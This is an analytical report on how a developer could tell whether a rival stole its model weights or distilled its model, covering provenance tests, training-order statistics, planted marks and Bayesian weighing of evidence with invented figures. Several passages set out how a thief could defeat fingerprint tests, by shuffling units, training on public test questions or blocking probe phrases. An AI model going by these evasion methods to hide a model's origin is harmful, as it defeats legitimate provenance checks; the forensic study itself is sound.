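Nobody outside Harrow can measure how much distillation contributed to its gain. According to CNAS, a proper experiment would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model. The researchers would also need Harrow's private data. So a sudden gain with no further detail is roughly as good evidence of distillation as of theft. Since the public record contains many distillation campaigns and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a rival,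 distillation should usually be the first guess.

### Details that would make a jump more telling

Harrow's model might rise to Northfield's level and stop there. A distilled model tends to come closest to the original on the subjects its developer queried the original about, so a match on thirty varied tests suggests theft more strongly than a match on coding alone. A match is weaker evidence when independent developers already score close together. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored between 60 and 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, and an honest newcomer to the frontier might well land in the same range. Harrow might also have stolen a model that Northfield has not released, in which case Harrow would overtake Northfield's public model.

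If both models are unusually good at writing verse and both give the same wrong length for the same river, they are probably related. But Harrow's model could have picked up both traits through distillation, like the slip in Portuguese. An ability that Northfield blocks its customers from using would be a better sign of theft, because Harrow could not easily have copied it through distillation. Harrow might still have developed the ability independently.

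A company that builds its own model normally makes smaller and weaker versions along the way, and a thief need not have any. But distillation reduces the number of steps, and developers do not release everything they train. A customer who sees no intermediate models cannot tell whether Harrow never made them or kept them private, though an engineer inside the company could.

Computing power may offer the best test, because a company that distills still has to train a model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight that the model uses on that token. If Harrow's model uses 100 billion weights at a time and learned from 15 trillion tokens, training it took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand modern chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 260 days. If Harrow had only a thousand chips and got them three months before the release,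 it did not train this model from scratch, with or without Northfield's answers. It must have started from somebody else's weights, either stolen or published. But outsiders will rarely be sure that Harrow had no other chips, and they may also have to guess the size of the model and its training data.

### When no gain appears

A rival with an unremarkable model may still have stolen weights. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, looked into security at the leading AI companies and heard about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had emerged in China. The Gladstone team was perplexed that anyone would expect thieves to show off what they had stolen. The Washington Times (2024) got the story from Gladstone's technology chief, Edouard Harris, who had heard it from an insider, so the official's argument may have been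 more careful than the newspaper's version of it.

A rival with secret possession would keep the stolen model off public leaderboards. CNAS describes a Chinese military unit, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, that has worked with a company on a system using DeepSeek's models, and nobody would learn how well such a system performs from a benchmark. Harrow could also use a stolen copy internally, to write code or check experiments. Its public models might then improve somewhat faster, but so would those of a company with better engineers. (Theft of a warhead design is a little easier to notice in this respect, since foreign seismometers could pick up Chinese nuclear tests.)

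A thief that releases a derived model might disguise it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a paper in which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China built tools to help distillation escape detection. A company with stolen weights would have at least as much reason to hide the theft. It might also need months to get the weights running, so the absence of a new model in the first weeks after a suspected theft is almost no evidence against it.

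A year without a visible jump in Harrow's product should reassure Northfield only a little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Northfield thinks there is a 20% chance that Harrow stole the weights and, if it did, a 30% chance that it used them in its product and a 70% chance that it hid them. A product running on stolen weights has a 10% chance of showing no visible jump in a year. A product running on Harrow's own models has a 90% chance of showing none, whether or not Harrow also has a hidden copy. After a year with no jump, the chance of a theft falls only from 20% to about 15.5%. The official's reasoning works well for stolen weights in the product, whose probability drops from 6% to less than 1%, but the chance that Harrow has a hidden copy rises slightly, from 14% to almost 15%.

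Edouard Harris reached the opposite conclusion to the official's, telling the newspaper that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis." The lack of a visible copy is consistent with that claim but gives it almost no support. How much that absence lowers the chance of a theft depends mainly on what the suspected thief would want the weights for. If Harrow were a struggling start-up with no government ties, Northfield might estimate a 90% chance, instead of 30%, that it would use stolen weights in its product. The same quiet year would then reduce the chance of a theft from 20% to about 5%.

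## Identifying a model by its answers or its weights

Northfield can learn more from what Harrow's model writes than from how well it scores. Two strong models may both answer a chemistry question correctly without being related. If they give the same unusual wrong answers to 39 out of 40 questions, they are probably related. Provenance tests look for patterns like this and estimate how often they would occur by chance.

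Most of these tests are fairly good at distinguishing related models from unrelated ones. Northfield's problem is harder, because a model that Harrow distilled from Northfield's answers is also related to Northfield's model. A test helps show theft only if it gives a different result for stolen weights than for a model trained on copied outputs.

### A model that gives the wrong name

Harrow's model introducing itself in Portuguese as Northfield's assistant is the weakest kind of fingerprint. In December 2024, users noticed that a real model, DeepSeek's V3, made a similar mistake and sometimes called itself ChatGPT.

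A language model learns by predicting text, so what it writes about itself depends on its training data. The web contains many chatbot conversations in which the assistant gives its name. If most of the assistants in a new model's training data introduce themselves as Northfield's, the model will tend to do the same unless its developer trains it to give another name. Harrow may have done that training mainly in English and Chinese, which would explain why the slip happens only in Portuguese.

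The name a model gives itself may not even come from its weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) shows that when a user sends the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 a message with no other instructions, the software around the model adds a line that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Whoever runs a model can rewrite a line like this in a minute, and a thief would probably do so immediately. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a correct name is almost no evidence either way.

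### Similar style

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measures how similar language models are by comparing their predictions of the next token. The researchers gave 32 published models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is," and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked as most likely to come next. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, then averaged the result over all the sentences. Some tokens are common everywhere, so they subtracted the overlap between the models' lists for different sentences.

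Pairs of models with no known connection had an average similarity score of 0.17, and models fine-tuned from a known original (trained further on new examples) scored 0.33 against it. But models that shared their training data and none of their weights scored 0.35, so they resembled each other about as much as a fine-tuned model resembles its original.

Each of those two averages rests on only three pairs, but the same pattern appeared in models from another company, which split text into tokens differently. They scored 0.35 against models trained on the same data, compared with 0.15 for unrelated pairs in the same experiment. Two models already scored 0.25 after less than 1% of their training, when they could answer only 2% of the factual questions, so the likeness can't be due only to both models having learned the right answers.

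Harrow and Northfield probably both train on much of the public web, which now includes a lot of text that Northfield's model wrote. Their models could easily end up with similar styles even if Harrow never opened an account with Northfield.

A simple comparison of outputs can go badly wrong for this reason. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier method that counts how often two models choose the same next token. Two models trained separately on nearly the same data matched 80% of the time, while one of them matched its own fine-tuned descendant only 77% of the time. Although the first pair was independent, the method gave a probability of only about 1 in 100,000 that two independent models would look that similar.

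TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing down a list of possible source models. Wu and colleagues tried it on five models that DeepSeek had made by training published Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. Among 33 candidates, the true starting model ranked first in one case and second, behind a close relative, in the other four. The researchers therefore avoid claiming to identify a model's exact origin.

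### Questions that relatives answer alike

A tester can get better results by choosing the questions carefully. Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and looks for ones that the original model gets wrong and that meet three conditions. The original model must keep choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered, it must clearly prefer that option, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The tester keeps the best 40 questions and asks the suspect each one four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's.

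In one example, the original was a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Its descendant agreed with it on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model agreed with it on 21. On 40 questions that Stemma chose, the descendant agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the cutoff set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged as related, Stemma identified 88% of the related pairs. It identified 94% in a second experiment that varied the models' hidden instructions and other settings, as a company might when building a product.

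*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses prompts no ordinary customer would write. Each one starts with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. A search program adjusts the gibberish until the original model only slightly prefers one word to another, such as "cat" to "dog." An unrelated model would share such a slight preference only by chance. The tester prepares 300 of these prompts and counts how many of the original's preferences the suspect model shares. To set the cutoff for a match, the tester first runs the prompts on 13 models known to be unrelated.

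The researchers tried this on five original models and 693 modified copies. The method found 81% to 98% of the copies using only the text of their replies, depending on the model and the type of modification. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models.

Those figures depend heavily on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method on their own collection of models, it did barely better than chance. They were promoting a competing method, but they also identified a likely reason for the poor result. They had prepared many of the fingerprints with plain text and then questioned the suspect models through a chat format, which changes the input. When they used plain text for both, one of the older methods ranked related and unrelated pairs slightly better than Stemma did, although Stemma still caught more related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Northfield would have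 to question Harrow's model through whatever format Harrow provides.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often a rival could evade the test. A rival that knew only the general idea evaded it about 3% of the time. One that also knew the opening instruction and the search settings, but not the word pairs, evaded it 83% of the time. A rival with the prompts and word pairs always evaded it. The researchers describe the second case as unrealistically generous to the rival. But their paper prints both the instruction and the settings, so a rival could know roughly that much about any test run as published, and Northfield would need its own private version.

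Stemma's error rates assume that the rival makes no such effort. Stemma's questions come from a well-known public exam, so Harrow could change its model's answers by training it on that exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing private questions instead.

### Testing many candidates at once

An investigator who does not know where a model came from may compare it with dozens of others, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each comparison, as it does with each added benchmark. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 independent comparisons have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

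Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, deal with this by judging all the candidates together. Their procedure tests whether the closest candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely sources and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. They evaluated it on 455 models, none with more than three billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

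The word "provable" in the title refers to a guarantee against missing a true source. With enough prompts, the list will include every true source at least 95% of the time, or at whatever rate the investigator chooses. Northfield would care more about falsely accusing an innocent company, which the guarantee does not cover in the same way. The statistical test checks whether all the candidates are equally far from the suspect. The TokenPrint results show that unrelated models can be at different distances for innocent reasons, such as shared training data. In the experiments, the procedure usually returned an empty list when no source was present, but those candidates were random unrelated models. If Harrow had distilled Northfield's model, that model would presumably stand out from the other candidates and be listed.

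### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to rule out shared training data as an explanation. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model sees it in random order. Models also tend to memorize recent examples better than earlier ones, so a finished model contains a faint record of that order.

To test Harrow's model, Northfield would take these steps:

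1. Pick a million passages at random from its own training data and note when its model saw each one.
2. Find out how probable each passage is according to Harrow's model.
3. Divide by the probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. Rank the passages by the result, rank them again by their place in the training order, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

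If Harrow built its model independently, the correlation should be close to zero, even if it trained on the same passages, because it would have used them in a different order. The calculation is valid as long as Northfield shuffled its data properly, whether or not it kept the order secret.

The result is a p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if Harrow's model had nothing to do with Northfield's training run. (It is not the probability that Harrow is innocent, which also depends on how likely a theft was to begin with.) For a correlation ρ over n passages, the p-value comes from the statistic

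t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)).

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 passages, t is about 1 and the p-value is about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. With the same correlation and a million passages, t is about 10 and the p-value is around 10⁻²³.

The researchers applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned models with between one billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three small models gave no clear signal, but further training had damaged all three, leaving them much worse at predicting the original training data. Six models unrelated to these training runs all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

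The test also revealed an unexpected error. Researchers often use a public model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which according to its documentation was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. The test did not detect the order of that dataset but did detect the order of the original one, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so somebody had apparently uploaded the wrong model.

A thief could not easily remove this record. In one experiment, researchers took a model halfway through its training, doubled the length of training, and still found the earlier order with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Harrow cannot train specifically against Northfield's order without knowing it. Harrow could train the model so heavily that the trace fades, but that would cost money and might damage the model. It could also block the test.

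The test would be easy to block because it is conspicuous. Some services report the probabilities that the test needs. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini would have cost only $179 at May 2025 prices, but their method would take 56 million separate requests. If Harrow's service returns only text, Northfield can ask it to continue each passage and check whether the next token is right. This worked on a model with seven billion weights, where three million passages with one reply each gave a p-value of about 0.0002.

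Northfield would also need a good reference model. In one case the researchers found nothing without a reference, even after 20 million tokens. When they used a reference trained on almost the same data in a different order, the p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁹. With Meta's Llama 3 as the reference, it fell only to 0.008. Northfield may have suitable models of its own, since even a much smaller related model gave a p-value of about 0.001.

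An outsider could check the result without seeing all of Northfield's data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the order of only some of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Text from a hidden copy

None of this would detect secret possession, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed a version of the test that needs only some text the suspect model has written, which an intelligence service might intercept.

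Northfield would go back to a copy of its model saved shortly before the end of training and repeat the last 1% or so several times, with the data in a new order each time. This produces several near-twins of the real model. If the intercepted text came from the real model, that model should assign it a higher probability than the twins do. The researchers simulated this with three published versions of a model with seven billion weights. From 640 tokens, about a page of text, they got a median p-value of 0.0014, but in a quarter of the trials the p-value was above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, the method also stopped working once the suspect model had received further training on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

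Even a clear match would show only that Northfield's model wrote the page, which anyone with an account could have asked it to do. The match would be evidence of theft if the page came from somewhere without access to Northfield's service, such as a military network with no internet connection.

### Stolen or distilled?

A 1% false alarm rate for one of these methods means that it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, because the researchers measured the rate on models with no known connection to the original. Harrow's innocent, or at least less serious, explanation is that it distilled Northfield's model, and nobody measured how often a distilled model would trigger a false alarm.

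Stemma's collection includes six models labeled as distilled, which Stemma should match to their originals. Their makers took the original's weights and trained them further on answers from a different, stronger model, so these models inherited the original's weights. Harrow would instead have trained its own weights on Northfield's answers.

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They checked how often several small models gave the same first word as the much larger DeepSeek-V3. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers matched it 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama without that training, so distillation moves a model toward its teacher. But two Qwen models that were not among DeepSeek's distilled models matched it 86% of the time, so agreement would have been a poor way to tell which models DeepSeek had distilled.

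The training-order test has a similar gap. It checks whether Harrow's model is independent of Northfield's training run, and a distilled model is not independent. The text-only version works because a model's ordinary answers contain a slight trace of its training order. A model trained on ten million of those answers might pick up some of that trace, though it would probably be far weaker than in a stolen copy because the answers contain so little of it. In one experiment, the test needed about six million tokens of a model's text to reach a p-value of 0.002 without retraining anything. A correlation as strong as in an ordinary fine-tuned copy would therefore point to theft, while a very weak one would not. This is a reasonable guess, but it is untested because the experiments included no purely distilled models.

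Other researchers are trying to detect distillation directly, as in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). A reliable method would help Northfield, because proof that Harrow had distilled its model would explain most of the resemblance without a theft.

| Test | What it compares | Largest models tested | Related models found | False alarms | Changes to the suspect that the researchers tried |
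|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Most likely next tokens | 32 billion weights | True source in the top two, five times out of five | No fixed cutoff | Compression |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unusual wrong answers | 14 billion | 88% | 1% | Further training, merging, compression, new settings |
| Hu and colleagues | Slight preferences between two words | 20 billion | 81–98% | 0–1.5% | Further training, compression, deliberate evasion |
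| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity within a group of candidates | 3 billion | Both sources found in 96% of cases | List of 2.1 models on average, when two were correct | Further training, compression |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Memory of the training order | 12 billion | p ≤ 10⁻⁸ in all but six of more than 40 cases | Set by the chosen p-value | Further training |

All of these models are small by current standards. At two bytes per weight, a three-terabyte file holds 1.5 trillion weights, 75 times as many as the largest model in the table's third row. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that larger models memorize more, so their test might work better on a frontier model. But frontier models go through much more training after the initial phase, and their developers may hide the models' reasoning, filter their answers and refuse to report probabilities. The tests' error rates for a case like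 Harrow's will be unknown until someone runs them on pairs of frontier models whose history is known.

### Comparing the weights

Northfield could avoid most of these problems if it had Harrow's weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them, so two separate runs end with different weights even if the finished models behave alike. Distillation would also leave Harrow with different weights, because Northfield's answers don't reveal the individual numbers in its file. A close match between the weights would therefore rule out both independent work and ordinary distillation.

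Harrow could disguise a stolen file by shuffling the units inside each layer of the model, along with their connections. The units have no natural order, so the shuffle wouldn't change any of the model's answers, but a number-by-number comparison with the original file would no longer find a match. An investigator can still search for the shuffle that makes the two files line up, or calculate quantities that stay the same in any order. Wu and colleagues describe several methods of this kind, including one that compares how two models respond internally to the same text and another that traces a model back to its random starting numbers.

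Some methods are unreliable even with access to the weights. Qiu and colleagues found that when they compared each suspect with up to 50 candidates, the method based on internal responses often flagged models wrongly.

Getting the weights is the bigger difficulty. If Harrow publishes them, anyone can examine them, but a company that knows its model is stolen has a strong reason not to publish. If Harrow doesn't publish, Northfield needs a court order or someone inside Harrow, such as the engineer who could copy some of the weights.

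### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute between two Chinese companies shows that people can disagree even when both sets of weights are public. At the end of June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained itself. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's analysis also appeared as a paper by Yoon and colleagues, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*.

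Their method uses the parts of a model that determine which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. They calculate how widely the numbers in those parts are spread in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, which the group called extraordinary.

Huawei denied the accusation on July 5. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had followed the license terms for the open-source code it used. Defenders of Pangu objected that the same measure gave high correlations for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

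That objection is serious. The method reduces 14 billion weights to a few curves with 48 points each, one per layer. If the spread tends to rise and fall similarly in most models of this design, curves from two unrelated models can easily have a high correlation. Interpreting the 0.927 would require knowing how often independent models with the same number of layers score that high, and a handful of comparisons can't establish this. The figure is not a p-value, although many readers probably read it almost as one.

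The dispute also had a human source, who claimed to work on Pangu. Soon after Huawei's denial, this person posted an anonymous letter accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. The writer said they had heard from coworkers that the team had taken steps to remove Qwen's "watermark," including deliberately training on bad data. If true, this would explain why a fingerprint might be weaker than expected. But the claim was secondhand and its source was anonymous. Because the letter appeared after the accusation was public, it could have been either independent confirmation or a reaction to the news.

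Neither the correlation nor Huawei's denial settles the matter. Huawei could have provided much better evidence by releasing copies of Pangu saved early in its training, which would show whether the model began with random numbers. Its critics could have used a test that lines up the individual weights and produces a real p-value.

Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a license that allows others to build on it, so the accusation does not involve a theft of secret weights. If it is true, Huawei misrepresented where its model came from and might have broken the license's requirement to give credit.

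### Planted marks

Northfield can also prepare for a theft by training a planted mark into its model. For example, it could teach the model to answer a particular meaningless phrase with a random 12-digit number. An unrelated model would have about one chance in a trillion of giving the same number.

A mark like this is unusually good at distinguishing theft from distillation. A copy of the weights would contain the number, but Harrow's ten million questions would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the answers would not include the number and a model trained on them could not learn it.

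Some developers add another type of mark, a *watermark*, to their model's text by slightly favoring certain words according to a secret rule. If software applies the rule as the model writes, the rule is not part of the weights, so a thief who runs the model with different software will produce unmarked text. But a company that trains its own model on the marked answers may teach it the same preference for those words. If Northfield used both marks, finding only the watermark in Harrow's model would suggest distillation, and finding the 12-digit number would suggest theft.

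A planted mark helps only if Northfield added it before the theft, and Hu and colleagues note that adding one can make the model slightly worse. Further training can also erase the mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks trained into a model. A thief might also block inputs that look like meaningless phrases. So if Harrow's model doesn't give the number, that is only weak evidence that Harrow is innocent.

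Northfield also has to keep the phrase secret. If the technician who sold the weights knew it, he could have told the buyer to remove it. If it became widely known, anyone could train it into an unrelated model, perhaps to get a competitor into trouble. Each use also reveals the phrase to Harrow, which can read its own records. Northfield would be wise to plant several marks and use them one at a time.

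Harrow could also dispute a positive result by claiming that Northfield tried thousands of strange phrases on Harrow's model, found one with a strange answer, and trained its own model to match. Northfield can prevent this by giving an auditor a sealed copy of the phrase and the number before releasing its model. The auditor can then run the test.

A planted mark might even help detect secret possession if an intelligence agency has a source inside Harrow. The agency could ask the source to type the phrase into the hidden model and report the answer. A fabricator like Curveball could not guess a 12-digit answer. He could try to get it from Northfield's public service, but Northfield can block the phrase there and record who tries it.

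## How the two kinds of evidence combine

Northfield will probably have several weak pieces of evidence against Harrow rather than one decisive piece. These might include a vague remark from an informant, a surprisingly good new Harrow model, and answers that resemble those of Northfield's own model. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, provides a way to combine them.

The rule starts with the odds between two hypotheses, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

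posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrived, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. During the Cold War, CIA analysts tried this method on questions such as whether a country was about to attack. According to Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the analysts estimated only the likelihood ratios, and a computer updated the odds. If an analyst thought that troop movements toward a border were twice as likely before a war as at other times, the computer doubled the odds of war.

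Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. That is, if an analyst assumes a hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence should not change how probable the others are.

### A worked example

Suppose an informant reports that Harrow has "got hold of" Northfield's model, Harrow's next release is much more capable than its last, and its answers match Northfield's in style. The figures below are invented and leave out secret possession for now. The middle rows give the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis.

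| | Stolen weights in the product | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Ambiguous report | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Capability jump | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Style match | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| All four multiplied | 0.004 | 0.02016 | 0.00005 |
| Posterior probability | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

To get the last row, divide each number in the row above by the sum of all three.

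All three pieces of evidence are more probable if Harrow stole the weights than if it did not. Together they multiply the odds of theft against independent work by 2,000, which almost rules out independent work. But theft is still unlikely, because the odds of theft against distillation started at 1 to 24 and rise only to about 1 to 5. The intelligence report multiplies those odds by 2.5, the jump by about 1.7 and the style match by about 1.1.

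The evidence has mostly raised the probability of distillation. Someone at Northfield could easily misread it as showing that Harrow stole the weights, because it almost certainly would not have arisen if Harrow had built its model honestly.

Suppose Northfield runs a provenance test that would be positive 90% of the time for stolen weights and 1% of the time for either distillation or independent work. A positive result is 90 times as probable under theft as under distillation, so it raises the odds of theft over distillation from 1:5 to about 18:1, and the probability of theft to about 95%. This one test helps establish theft far more than three pieces of evidence that mainly distinguish copying from independent work, because it distinguishes theft from distillation.

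### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Northfield has not run the provenance test, and it learns that the informant only heard people at a conference talking about Harrow's surprising new model. Those people would have talked about the jump whether Harrow had stolen the weights, distilled the model or built it independently. Once analysts know about the jump, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should drop it. The probability of theft then falls from 17% to about 7%.

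This is circular reporting between the two kinds of evidence. The report looked independent of the jump in benchmark scores because it came from a human source, but it was a distorted account of those same scores.

Counting one report several times is just as misleading. If three informants repeat a genuine remark from a single Harrow employee and an analyst treats them as independent, the probability of theft rises from 17% to 33% with the second informant and 55% with the third. Nobody has learned anything new. (Curveball's many reports all depended on one man's honesty.)

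Often the analyst won't know whether a second informant is independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he is repeating the first informant, and so would give the same report whether the rival stole the weights or distilled the model. If he is independent, the probability of his report is 50% under theft and 20% under distillation, as it was for the first informant. The overall probability of his report is then 85% under theft (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 76% under distillation (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), a ratio of only 1.1, compared with 2.5 for a report known to be independent. Even a 30% chance that he is repeating the first informant would lower the ratio to about 1.5.

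Behavioral evidence can overlap too. The worked example assumes that, among companies that distill, those with a jump are no more likely than the others to show a style match. But a company that distills heavily will probably show both. Suppose half of distillers do it heavily, with a 50% chance of a jump and a 95% chance of a style match, and the other half do it lightly, with chances of 10% and 45%. The averages are still 30% and 70%, as in the table, but the chance of seeing both rises from 21% to 26%. This makes distillation a better explanation and reduces the probability of theft from 17% to 14%.

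Zlotnick recommends this kind of split when a hypothesis covers several different situations. In his example, a large country threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" could mean either that the large country is applying heavy pressure or that it is doing very little, but the earlier threats have already ruled out the second possibility. Troop movements are nearly as likely with heavy pressure as with an invasion, so they hardly change the odds, even though they look like strong evidence of an invasion.

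The style match in the Harrow example works the same way. If it comes first, it is about 2.2 times as probable under theft as under "no theft," which at that point is an even mixture of distillation and independent work. If it comes after the report and the jump, the ratio is only 1.2, because "no theft" then almost certainly means distillation. The order of the evidence doesn't change the final probabilities, but analysts who join an investigation late may be surprised by how little a striking resemblance adds.

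Analysts can also double count their own expectations, which is harder to notice. In 1962, Cuban refugees said they had seen what looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst might have doubted them because he thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish. His low prior odds already reflected that belief, so if he also lowered the report's likelihood ratio because of it, he counted it twice. An analyst who is sure that China steals everything can make the opposite mistake by accepting a weak report because it fits that belief, then citing the report as confirmation.

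### Where the prior comes from

The 2% prior has a large effect on the result, and nobody can look it up, because a successful theft may never become public. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* says that analysts see many of the events they study as so unusual that history seems irrelevant. It also says that people who make quick judgments tend to think a scenario is likely when they can easily imagine it. Most people in AI security can easily imagine Chinese hackers copying a file of weights.

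One way to get a prior is to break the theft into steps. Northfield might estimate a 50% chance that Harrow or its government has tried to steal the weights, a 25% chance that such an attempt succeeds, and an 80% chance that the thief gets the copy running. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of possession. If there is a 20% chance that a holder would put the copy in a public product, the prior is 2% for stolen weights in the product and 8% for secret possession. Each estimate is still a guess, but a security engineer can debate the chance that an attempt succeeds without knowing Harrow's business plans.

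Some evidence concerns causes rather than effects, and analysts can easily get its direction wrong. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warnings would deter the Soviets, which would lower the odds of missiles. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically might instead raise the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give a warning if missiles were coming. Similarly, a public threat by Northfield to prosecute anyone who steals its weights might suggest that it has found signs of a theft, but might also discourage one. Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even before the news, estimating what they would be after it, and using those new odds as the likelihood ratio.

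Evidence about a government's or company's intentions also becomes outdated. Soviet leaders said in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Zlotnick points out that no analyst would treat such an assurance as a permanent commitment. A reliable report in January that Harrow had no stolen weights is only weak evidence about December, because Harrow could have stolen them in between. A reliable report that it had them stays useful longer, because thieves rarely delete what they stole.

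### A negative test and a good source

With the three pieces of evidence in the table, a negative provenance test would reduce the probability of theft from 17% to 2%. But that calculation leaves out the possibility that Harrow holds the weights secretly, which a test of its public model can't detect.

Suppose a much better source, a Harrow engineer, describes the size of the file and the server that holds it. Northfield estimates a 10% chance of getting such a report if Harrow has a copy, public or hidden, and a 0.2% chance if it does not. The next table starts with the priors from the previous section and adds the engineer's report, then a negative test. It leaves out the earlier evidence to keep the calculation simple.

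| | Stolen weights in the product | Secret possession | No stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| After the engineer's report | 17% | 68% | 15% |
| After a negative test | 2% | 80% | 18% |

The test has almost ruled out stolen weights in the product, but the total probability that Harrow has a copy has fallen only from 85% to 82%. The test result is consistent with the engineer's report, because he never said that Harrow sells the stolen model.

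If Northfield had left secret possession off its list and added the 8% it had given that hypothesis to "no stolen copy," the same report would have raised the probability of theft to about 50%, and the same negative test would then have cut it to 9%. Northfield would probably have decided that the engineer was mistaken or lying. Omitting that one hypothesis would have caused this error even if every probability Northfield assigned to the evidence was correct.

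Incriminating evidence about the public model also does little to reveal a hidden copy. Suppose 8% of companies that distill also secretly hold stolen weights. If one of these companies releases a model with a capability jump and a style match, the chance that it holds stolen weights is still 8%, because both come from the distillation.

### Planted reports and disguised models

The engineer's report is strong evidence because Northfield would rarely hear something like it if Harrow had no copy. Even a small chance that somebody planted the report weakens it considerably. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a third party would send a false engineer with this story if Harrow were innocent, perhaps to get Harrow into trouble. The probability of such a report with no theft rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 8. The report then raises the probability of possession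 from 10% to 48%, rather than to 85%.

How much possible deception weakens a report also depends on the circumstances in which the rival would plant one. If Harrow would send a false engineer only to mislead Northfield about a real theft, the possibility of deception weakens his account of how the theft happened, but not the report as evidence of theft. Analysts should therefore estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each important claim in a report.

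Deception also affects behavioral evidence. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) warn that an adversary may suppress evidence as well as manipulate it. If Harrow has disguised a stolen model, the chance that a provenance test detects it might fall from 90% to 30%. A positive result would still be 30 times as probable under theft as under distillation, but a negative result would be about 70% as probable, up from 10%. A possible disguise is therefore a reason to distrust a negative result much more than a positive one.

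### False precision

One objection is that these numbers are invented, and that a calculation producing "95%" makes guesses look like measurements. CIA analysts raised the same concern. Critics of the method told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on exact likelihood ratios and that most of them thought in words. The CIA paper *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* acknowledges "certain reservations" about how widely the method applies, and describes its results on the Middle East as less satisfying than those of the other two projects.

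Defenders of the method replied that analysts who write "probably" disagree just as much, but readers can't see the disagreement. This is a good argument for stating numbers, but it doesn't justify treating the result as accurate to the nearest percent. Northfield can give each number a range and see how much the result changes across that range. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter by Heuer, similarly advises analysts to state their assumptions and check how much their conclusions depend on them.

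The next table does this for the first example. Each row changes one figure and keeps the rest the same, except that any change in the prior for theft is offset by an equal and opposite change in the prior for distillation.

| Figure changed | Range | Theft, before the test | Theft, after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of theft | 0.5% to 5% | 5% to 35% | 81% to 98% |
| Chance of the report under distillation | 40% to 10% | 9% to 28% | 90% to 97% |
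| Chance of the style match under distillation | 80% to 50% | 15% to 22% | 94% to 96% |
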